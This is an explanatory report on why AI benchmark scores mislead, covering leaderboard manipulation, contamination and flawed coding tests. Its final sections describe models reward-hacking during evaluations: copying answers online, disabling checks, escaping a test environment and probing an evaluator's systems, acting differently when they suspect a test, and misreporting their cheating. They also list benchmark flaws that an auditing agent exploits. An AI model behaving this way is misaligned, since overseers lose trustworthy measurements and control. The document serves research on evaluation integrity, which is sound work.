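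In September 2025 Arena also began to discard votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns, to counter fraud. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* describes an attack in which someone identifies the model behind an anonymous answer, with more than 95% accuracy, and votes for or against that model. In an offline simulation of Arena without defences, about a thousand votes were enough to move a model up or down the ranking.

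### Llama 4

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it announced that one of the models, Maverick, had scored 1,417 on Arena, which put it in second place. The announcement mentioned that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", but customers could not download that version. Arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then tested the version that Meta had released, and it came 32nd.

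A drop of thirty places is too large to be luck. The leaderboard had ranked a different model from the one customers received, so a company that chose Maverick for its rank would have been misled even if every vote was honest and the rating was perfectly accurate.

Some critics also accused Meta of contamination, meaning that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, denied this. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, until recently Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the team had fudged the results a little by using different models for different benchmarks. LeCun did not run the Llama team, but his account fits what happened on Arena. Both his account and Al-Dahle's denial can be true, because a company can pick a different model for each test without training any of them on the test questions.

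To get a score on Arena's public leaderboard before releasing a model, a developer must now confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

### What voters reward

Arena published more than 2,000 battles involving Llama 4. The experimental version of Maverick gave long, enthusiastic answers with many emojis. Its rank suggests that voters liked these answers, but the battles alone don't show how much the friendly tone contributed to that rank.

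The effect of style is easier to measure across many models. In August 2024 Arena's organisers added style to the Bradley-Terry formula. If β is the logarithm of a model's strength, the extended formula is

log-odds that i beats j = βᵢ − βⱼ + γ × (style of i's answer − style of j's answer)

Style here can be the length of an answer or the number of headings, lists and bold phrases in it. The program estimates γ and the models' strengths together from all the votes. Length mattered far more than formatting. After the correction, some small models with long-winded answers, such as GPT-4o mini, fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

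Even a moderate preference for style can matter more than selective disclosure. Suppose two models are equally good, but one always writes longer answers, which adds 0.25 to its log-odds of winning. It will then win about 56% of their battles, a lead of 43 points on Arena's scale. That is about four times what Arena estimates a developer gains by picking the luckiest of 50 tests.

A developer can benefit from this without knowing about it. If longer answers have tended to win people's votes, training against a reward model trained on those votes will favour longer answers. Testing several versions on Arena selects for style in the same way. The engineers may believe they have made the model more helpful, and they may be partly right.

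This is also the main difficulty with the correction. A long answer sometimes wins because padding makes it look thorough, and sometimes because it contains something useful that the short one left out. The formula treats both as style, so it may lower a model's score for being thorough. It also misses any feature that nobody has thought to measure, and some features, such as flattery, are harder to count than headings.

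Arena has continued to adjust its formula. In August 2025 it went back to the ordinary version for its leaderboard of search tools, because style affected votes there differently. In May 2026 it began counting votes from battles that start in the middle of an ordinary chat. It found that voters favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if its developer had also made the model used earlier in the chat. Arena now estimates and removes both effects.

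### The same model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. Players start without being told the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many levels a model completes and how many actions it needs compared with human testers, so a charming style doesn't help. But the score also depends on the *harness*, the software around the model that determines, among other things, what it can remember from one move to the next.

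In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI examined why its model GPT-5.6 Sol was scoring so badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time, using only the record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part of it. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material when space ran out. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

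ARC Prize now tests models with both a standard harness and an adapted one, and the choice of harness changes whether OpenAI or Anthropic has the higher-scoring model. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 100% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher on the standard harness, at 81.2%, but ARC Prize's *Results* table, which lists one figure for each model, puts GPT-6.2 ahead by 100% to 97.7%.

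A gap of 30 points need not be a sign of gaming, because the two harnesses serve different purposes. Someone choosing a product wants to know what the model can do with the memory features that come with it. The adapted harness is the better test of that, and the standard one underestimates the model. A researcher comparing models under identical conditions needs the standard harness. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* draws much the same distinction, and in it ARC Prize promises to report both results with clear labels. Higher spending does not explain the adapted runs' better scores either. For GPT-6 Astra, Astra 6.2's predecessor, the best adapted run cost about $19,000 and the best standard run about $26,000.

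Some adaptations would be gaming. In a response included in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet says a harness may not contain knowledge about the benchmark or be built specially to solve it. He accepts general settings if every customer can use them and the developer reports the settings and the cost. The experimental Maverick would fail a similar test because customers could not get it.

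Disclosure only helps if people compare scores produced in the same way. ARC Prize's table lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July 2026 and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September in the same column, but the first score comes from the standard harness and the second from the adapted one. On the standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement for two months. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for announcing an era of artificial general intelligence based on the higher score, although ARC Prize had published both GPT-6 scores on the day of the launch.

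## How much of a rising benchmark score is real progress?

Even if a developer keeps the harness fixed and publishes every result, a score can still be too high because the model may have seen the test questions in training. Language models learn from huge collections of web text, and the popular benchmarks are on the web. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) introduced a tool for searching such collections and used it to look for test questions in DCLM-baseline, a public set of training text. It found 27.7% of MMLU's questions there and 32.6% of those from ARC-Challenge, a science test unrelated to ARC-AGI.

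### Leaks and near-copies

Such contamination can inflate a score by a little or a lot, depending on what leaked. A model trained on only the question still has to work out the answer, unless the answer leaked too and the model can reproduce it from memory. Training on near-copies, such as reworded questions or a new dataset built from an old benchmark, can also inflate a score, even if the exact wording of the test was never in the training data.

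Developers commonly search their training data for strings of words that also appear in the test, but *BAITBENCH* (2026) points out that paraphrases can get past this check. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, checking for identical wording, near-duplicates and similar meanings. Such searches need the training data, which most developers do not release. *Position* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that most models have no public figures on how far their training data overlaps with the tests, and that outsiders cannot measure the overlap directly.

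Outsiders can still look for signs in a model's behaviour that it has memorised a benchmark. One method is to hide part of a question that can't be worked out from the rest and ask the model to fill it in. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all filled in the hidden part correctly much more often for established benchmarks than for newly generated questions. With code, a tester can compare a model's solution with the official one. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a coding benchmark, found little resemblance between them, which makes word-for-word copying unlikely. This check would not detect a model that remembered only the idea behind a solution.

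### Many attempts at one test

A score can also be too high without any leak when it comes from the best of many versions, because part of that version's lead is luck, as on Chatbot Arena. On a fixed test, the luck comes from which questions were chosen. If each of 27 versions would answer 80% of all possible questions correctly, and their mistakes were unrelated, the best would score about 83.6% on a 500-question test. In practice, versions of one model mostly fail on the same questions, so the gain is smaller.

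A whole field can fit its methods to a benchmark without anyone intending to. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes how researchers keep the techniques that raise the score on a popular benchmark, so the techniques that survive suit that benchmark in particular. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes a similar problem in coding, where developers often tune their harnesses on part of the test they later report scores for.

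Searching the training data would not reveal this kind of tuning, because the questions were never in it. Evaluators can test for it by writing new questions of the same kind and checking whether scores fall. But contamination also makes scores fall on new questions, so a drop alone doesn't identify the cause.

### How SWE-bench works

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. Each task comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects, where someone reported a problem (an *issue*) and a programmer fixed it and supplied tests for the fix. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, then writes a change to the code (a *patch*) without seeing the tests.

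A program grades the patch by running two sets of tests. The first set failed before the human fix and passed after it. The second set passed both before and after, and checks whether the patch breaks anything that already worked. The model gets credit only if every test passes. This is cheap and needs no human judgement, but the programmers wrote the tests to check one particular fix and had no reason to allow for other fixes.

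In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept 500 that seemed fair. This set, SWE-bench Verified, became the standard measure of coding ability. In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tests.

### The February 2026 audit

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details of the original fix. For one task, the requested change was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the issue.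 In another 26, the tests checked for functionality nobody had requested. One of those issues described one bug in a maths function, but the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests covered all three.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI picked. Those tasks were hard for its model, so the share of unfair ones was bound to be higher than in the whole benchmark. Still, the 82 unfair tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record.

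OpenAI then looked for contamination. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, trying different approaches to elicit anything they had memorized. All three could reproduce the official fix or the text of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of both from a task's ID alone, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5 had been given the answers, so another model checked the strongest cases to make sure its questions had not revealed too much. The examples OpenAI published show that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI did not report how many.

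Unfair tests and contamination make each other worse. In one task from Django, a framework for building websites, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only` that the issue does not clearly ask for. A good programmer who had never seen the official fix would probably fail. GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. It solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, or 6.2% of the benchmark, which is slightly more than the best score had risen over the previous six months.

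OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, so it stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Memorisation clearly helped with some tasks, but it could explain a rising score only if newer models had memorised more than older ones, which OpenAI did not test. According to *SWE Atlas*, Anthropic instead screens for problems that a model seems to have memorised and leaves them out of its headline scores.

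### SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, launched SWE-Bench Pro in September 2025 with longer tasks and code that it expected to be new to the models. GPT-5 led with 23.3%. Eight months later the best score on the 731 public tasks was 80.3%.

Part of that rise came from changes in how models were tested, not from better models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that scores improved significantly in February 2026, when Epoch upgraded its harness and raised its limits. Scale AI's later leaderboard, *SWE-Bench Pro*, lists GPT-5 at 36.3% with high reasoning effort, no cost limit and up to 250 turns per task.

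OpenAI also audited Pro and published the results in July 2026 as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents reviewed them and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers, with five assigned to each task, found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of Pro.

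Most of the faults in Pro push scores down, so they don't show that scores were 30% too high. A model loses credit for good work if the tests are too strict, or if the instructions are misleading or leave out something that the tests check. Scores go up when the tests check too little and pass incomplete work. Engineers chose this fault more often than any other on 9.4% of the tasks, which leaves about 25% with faults that penalise good work. If those faults always made a model fail, no model could score much above 75%. One scored 80.3%, so either it guessed, remembered or looked up details that it could not have worked out, or the engineers judged some tasks too harshly.

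*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a thorough repair of the benchmark by Scale AI and another company, Reflection AI. They changed or dropped 480 of the 731 tasks, leaving 642. By their count, 403 of the 480 had the kind of fault that makes correct solutions fail, and 56 had a fault that makes a task too easy. Without the 247 faults in the grading software and its environment, the first kind still outnumbers the second by 156 to 56.

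One task concerned a Mac application whose name the software could not read. The models reported it as "Sample.app", but the hidden test required "Sample". After the engineers added the missing detail to the instructions, all five systems solved the task, which none had solved before. Of the 27 tasks with repaired instructions, 18 had not been solved by any system in their original version, and all the frontier systems now solve 15 of them.

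Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the repaired set. It had no internet access, so it could not copy official solutions from GitHub, as a frontier model had earlier done on 351 tasks. When the team blocked the site, that model passed only 237 of those tasks.

The 99.4% may still overstate the model's ability a little. Dan and colleagues found some of the faults by studying where Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 failed, so they were more likely to notice an unfair task if one of those models had failed it. But Kimi K3, which played no part in that search, scored 97.5%. Memorization is harder to rule out because the official fixes are older than the models. It should help less than before, since a model no longer needs to remember details that the instructions now state.

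### New questions

Retests are the best way to find out how much of a score depends on particular questions, and the first famous one was encouraging. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt two test sets of labelled images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which researchers had been tuning models to for almost ten years. They drew new images from the same sources and followed the original procedures. In terms of accuracy, their analysis splits each model's drop into three parts:

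A_old − A_new = (A_old − A_D) + (A_D − A_D′) + (A_D′ − A_new)

A_old and A_new are the model's accuracy on the old and new tests. A_D is its accuracy on all images of the kind in the old test, and A_D′ is the same for the new test. The first bracket is the effect of tuning to the old test, which Recht and colleagues call the adaptivity gap. The second bracket is positive if the new images are harder, and the third is due to chance in which images were sampled.

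When Recht and colleagues tested existing models on new images, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Chance accounts for only about a point of this. The newest models tended to drop less, although they came after ten years of tuning and should have dropped the most if tuning were to blame. On CIFAR-10, one older network fell from 93.0% to 84.9% and the best one from 98.4% to 95.5%, so the best network's lead grew from 5.4 points to 10.6. Some of that growth comes from the scale, because a model near 100% has few points to lose. The best network's errors nearly tripled, while the older one's roughly doubled. The order of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, ImageNet scores returned almost exactly to their original levels.

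Some language models did worse in a similar test. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 1,205 new maths problems, written by people in the style of GSM8k, a standard benchmark. Human solvers completed slightly more of the new problems than the old ones in 15 minutes, so the new set was no harder. Yet models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new set, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of the old test tended to drop further, which suggests that some had partly memorised it.

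The scores of the leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, hardly dropped. Their developers may have filtered the training data better, or the models may have been good enough at arithmetic not to need the leaked answers. Zhang and colleagues prefer the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score didn't drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Even the models that had memorised most could do some arithmetic, since Phi-2's score dropped by 6% but it still solved more than half of the new problems.

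Newer coding benchmarks make retesting routine. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) introduced a version of SWE-bench that keeps adding recent issues. Leading systems scored poorly on it, but the new issues may also be harder than the old ones. Without a check like the one with human solvers, it is hard to tell how much of the poor performance is due to harder issues and how much to systems no longer being able to rely on memorized answers.

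### Rankings and levels

Moritz Hardt argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) that benchmarks have mainly been good for ranking models. Researchers trained the main image networks from scratch on ImageNot, a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it, and the networks ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy figures, however, don't carry over even between similar datasets. A benchmark can therefore be a good guide to which of two models is better without reliably predicting how often either will be right. SWE-Bench Pro fits this pattern. According to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) announcement, the same four models led on it as on SWE-Bench Verified, but with considerably lower scores.

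Hardt thinks that language models have made rankings less reliable too. ImageNet-era networks all learned from the same training set, but developers of language models choose their own data, and some include far more material resembling the tests than others do. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task" and do not consider it malpractice. Adding maths exercises to the training data, for example, leaks no test questions, but it can place a worse model above a better one.

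Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave 61 models the same practice on 24 benchmarks by training each model on each benchmark's practice questions before testing it. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average tau between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks ranked about seven in eight model pairs in the same order, up from about three in four.

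Much of the disagreement between benchmarks seems to come from unequal preparation. But the largest models in the experiment had 14 billion parameters, so it is less certain that the same holds for the leading commercial ones. The method also needs a stock of practice questions, although *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) presents a variant that doesn't need them. How well the developer prepared a model still matters to a customer who wants to use it as released, and the three researchers still recommend the ordinary test for that purpose.

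A stable ranking doesn't show how much of a rise in scores is real. If the same questions leaked to every developer and added ten points to every score, the ranking would not change.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Even a model that has never seen the test may write patches that pass it but are useless. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, examined this in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). It recruited four maintainers, the programmers who decide what goes into an open-source project, to review 296 AI-written patches for three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers did not know who or what had written the patches. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, and most had passed the automated tests.

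Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before. They accepted 68% of these, which METR treats as a perfect score, so a model scores 50% if maintainers accept its patches for 34% of the tasks. On this scale, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 points lower than the automated grader's, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some did not fix the problem.

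The study is less informative about the pace of progress. Scores from the maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated scores, but the standard error is 5.5, and the difference is much smaller among models that set records when they came out. METR calls this weak evidence. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after a review. METR expects that better instructions would solve many of the problems with code quality. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the improvement the maintainers saw was mostly in code quality, which the automated tests are not designed to measure.

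A more recent benchmark, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), applies maintainers' standards to newer models. Open-source maintainers helped set the criteria, and a patch that fails an essential one scores zero. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in the results. In October 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. The tasks are larger than those in METR's study and are scored differently, so the percentages are not comparable with METR's. Still, the score clearly leaves much more room for improvement than one would expect from the 99.4% on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro.

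Cognition also lists scores for six models on the previous version of its benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra came first and second on both versions. A model called SWE-2 went from third place to last, and its score fell from 50.0% to 23.9%.

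## Do AI models game their own tests?

The frontier model that copied official fixes from GitHub on 351 SWE-Bench Pro tasks did this during the test, so its score would have been too high even if its developer had kept every question out of the training data and published every result. AI researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by exploiting a loophole in a task or its grading without doing the work the task was meant to measure.

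### How training rewards shortcuts

Developers train many models by *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task many times, a *grader* (a program, another model or a person) scores each attempt, and an algorithm makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. The algorithm uses only the score. If the grader runs tests on code, an attempt that repairs the code and an attempt that disables the failing test can both earn full marks.

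Suppose a model at first repairs a difficult program in 1 attempt out of 100 and gets past the tests with a trick in 2. If training increases both in proportion until the model almost never fails, two thirds of its attempts will use the trick. In general, the trick's final share is

b / (h + b)

where h is the initial rate of honest solutions and b is the initial rate of tricks. If the model could already repair the program half the time, the same trick would end up with a share of only about 4%. Real training is messier than this, but the formula suggests that tricks will be most common on tasks a model can hardly solve.

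A model can game its tests without any engineer wanting it to. On Chatbot Arena, by contrast, someone at Meta decided to enter a version of Llama 4 that customers could not get. A model that tricks its grader misleads its own developer first, which hurts a developer who wants to sell a good programming tool. But developers choose the tasks and the graders, and they have less reason to look for tricks that raise a score they are about to publish.

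The habit may also spread. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* explains that reinforcing one trick makes that sequence of actions more likely, and then investigates whether the model also becomes more likely to use other tricks on other tasks. (The title gives the answer.)

Models can also pick up cheating from each other without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran experiments on 20,111 *agents*, which are models that work through a task in many steps using software tools. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no teammate's work. In the first round, when there was nothing to copy, 33% cheated. However, the instructions had told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, which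 one could read as permission.

### What CAISI found in its logs

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched the records of its past tests for cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman count a model as cheating when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator implemented it. The model need not break an explicit rule or know that it is doing anything wrong. CAISI argues in its *Background* that only the evaluator's intent matters for the validity of a measurement. This is sensible, because a misunderstanding can inflate a score as much as a deliberate trick, but it makes CAISI's figures weak evidence about the models' honesty.

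CAISI distinguishes two kinds of cheating. In one, *solution contamination*, the model finds information during the test that gives the answer away. (Contamination of the training data happens before the test.) Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, in which the player has to find a secret string called a flag. GPT-5 and an older OpenAI model, o3, searched the web for accounts by past contestants and sometimes copied the flag from them. On SWE-bench Verified, where models have to fix bugs in software, o3 looked up newer versions of the software that already contained the fix.

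In *grader gaming*, the model exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring. CVE-Bench asks a model to attack a server through one known vulnerability, but the grader checks only whether the attack had the right effect, such as making the server stop responding. Several models crashed the server without using that vulnerability. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an internal check fail, and it switched off the check instead. For agents that build AI models, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) similarly distinguish tampering with the evaluator from accessing data the agent should not see.

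| Benchmark | Kind of cheating | Share of logs where cheating produced a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

These figures are lower bounds because the AI reviewers may have missed some cases. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), several AI reviewers rated each transcript, CAISI averaged their ratings, and people then confirmed the successful cases.

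The averages also hide differences between models. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini gamed the grader in five of the 498 tasks it attempted (1%), while the other four models never did. On CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in a few of the 15 tasks, so the 4.8% rate may reflect the design of those tasks as much as the models' tendency to cheat.

Failed attempts were much more common than successful ones, according to CAISI. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none succeeded. All five models on SWE-bench Verified edited the tests on at least one task, which gained them nothing because the scoring system restores the original tests before grading. The number of attempts is a better guide to how a model behaves than the number of successes, which is more useful for estimating how far its score is wrong.

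Solution contamination can have a larger effect in other evaluations. CAISI describes an earlier case in which Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%.

### What BenchJack could exploit

CAISI looked for what models had done. At Berkeley, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, investigated how much a determined cheat could get away with. They reviewed reported cases of reward hacking and sorted the underlying flaws into eight classes:

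- The model and the grader share an environment, so the model can interfere with the grading.
- The model can reach the answers, on the same machine or online.
- The grader runs code or commands that the model supplied.
- An AI judge reads the model's answer without protection against text that manipulates the judge.
- The grader looks for matching words that a wrong answer could also contain.
- The scoring rules have gaps, so that something easier than the task earns full marks.
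- The grader trusts test results or other signals that the model could have altered.
- The model has permissions it does not need, such as unrestricted internet access.

Their system, BenchJack, has a coding agent audit a benchmark in three stages. The agent first works out how the benchmark runs and scores its tasks. It then searches for the eight kinds of flaw, and finally writes a program to get the highest possible score without solving any of the tasks. To keep the audit realistic, the program must go through the benchmark's official procedure and use only the information and actions available to a model taking the test.

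BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks. On nine of them, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, it got a near-perfect score without solving any tasks. The exception was AgentBench, which mixes different kinds of task, and where BenchJack could exploit fewer than 90% of the tasks. Most of the flaws affected either one task or the whole benchmark, and one serious flaw that affects the whole benchmark is enough for a near-perfect score.

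Wang and colleagues then had another AI agent repair the benchmarks. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones when it searched again. The share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks. On these four, further rounds of repair brought the share from near 100% to under 10%. BenchJack found no more exploits on two of them, WebArena and OSWorld, though another tool or a more capable model might. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable after the first repair. Wang and colleagues blame basic design choices that a patch cannot undo, such as running the model and the grader in the same place.

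A benchmark can be exploitable without models exploiting it. BenchJack had the benchmark's code and was told to look for loopholes, while a model taking the test normally gets no such instruction. Although BenchJack could exploit nearly every task in SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found successful cheating in only about 0.3% of its logs for that benchmark. The nine near-perfect scores are therefore a reason to check the transcripts behind a high score, but not to assume that most published scores are false.

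Such a check sometimes makes a large difference. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a model whose developers reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the official fixes in the projects' histories. Excluding those answers leaves a score of about 61%, though the model might have solved some of those problems without copying.

### How often models cheat

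The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a broader count in July 2026. In its cybersecurity tests, a model has to reach a flag by hacking only permitted targets and following set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts a model as cheating if it takes a shortcut to the goal that goes outside the task's scope or breaks the rules. Unlike CAISI's percentages, AISI's include failed attempts.

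The Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports a sample of five models with 475 runs each. An AI monitor read the models' reasoning and actions, and AISI checked the monitor against cases that people had identified. Every model tried to cheat in some of its runs. They commonly searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that were not the target, or probed the evaluation software for the answer.

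In one test, AISI made a set-up mistake that left the task impossible. The model kept looking for another way, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems. The attempt failed and did no damage. In the same month, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face while looking for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

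AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, and concluded that the details of training matter more. But CAISI cites a study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, who made impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that more capable models generally cheated more. The two findings may be compatible. A more capable model is better at finding tricks but needs them less often, except on impossible tasks, which no model can pass without one. AISI's five models are also too few to rule out a trend.

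Asking the models whether they cheated is not a reliable way to find out. Their answers did not consistently disclose the cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often omitted it too. AISI's staff therefore read transcripts by hand before publishing a capability score, and as far as they know, no undetected cheating has inflated their published results.

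A second study from July 2026 found far more successful cheating than CAISI had. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks for the security company Dreadnode and reported that 37.1% of passes involved cheating. Kouremetis contrasts this with CAISI's 0.3% for Cybench, which is a share of all logs rather than of passes. The average pass rate was 41.5%, and 26.1% counting only honest passes, so cheating produced a pass in about 15% of all runs, still about fifty times CAISI's figure. Newer models may explain part of the gap, since CAISI caught only o3 and GPT-5 copying Cybench flags, and both were among the more recent and capable models it had tested.

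Kouremetis also tried telling the models not to cheat. With the strictest warning, which listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But warnings made four models cheat more, and some cheating moved from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure.

Both of these studies used hacking tasks, where it is unusually hard to tell a clever solution from a forbidden one. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, covers ordinary tasks. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the company counts as cheating tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an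 agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using. People might call a human colleague who did that careless rather than a cheat, so this definition is wider than CAISI's or AISI's.

Among the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest, at 62.8%. InternetUA lists 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. Because the measure averages 25 scenarios, a model that always cheats in one and never in the others scores 4%. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models could therefore come from a single scenario. Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25.

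Differences between models from the same company support AISI's view that training matters a great deal. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, while Gemini 4 Hydrogen, whose report is dated only six days earlier, cheated in 18.6%.

A cheating rate is itself a metric, and developers now have a reason to lower it. Training a model to cheat less can lower the rate, but it might also teach the model to cheat in ways that the monitor misses. How likely this is depends on how good the monitor is. Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, found that an AI judge was very good at recognising reward hacking in clear cases. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, argues that both human and AI judges can be unreliable, and instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when a model uses one. The program reliably detects the use of planted loopholes, but a model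 may also find others.

### When a model suspects a test

Some models work out which test they are taking and use that to cheat. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes identified the benchmark from its questions, then found the answers online and decoded them. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It matters most in tests of behaviour, because a model that recognises one may behave better than it otherwise would.

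The simplest way to measure this awareness is to read the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports a test that AISI ran before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of runs, the model considered whether it was in an evaluation. Researchers can also test whether a model can tell evaluations from real use, as Souly, Kirk and colleagues did with four earlier models in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026).

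A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it, so Anthropic looks for signs in the model's internal workings. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the company's finding that awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% for Opus 5, an earlier model. A model can consider the possibility of a test and then ignore it, so the 43% is consistent with AISI's 96%.

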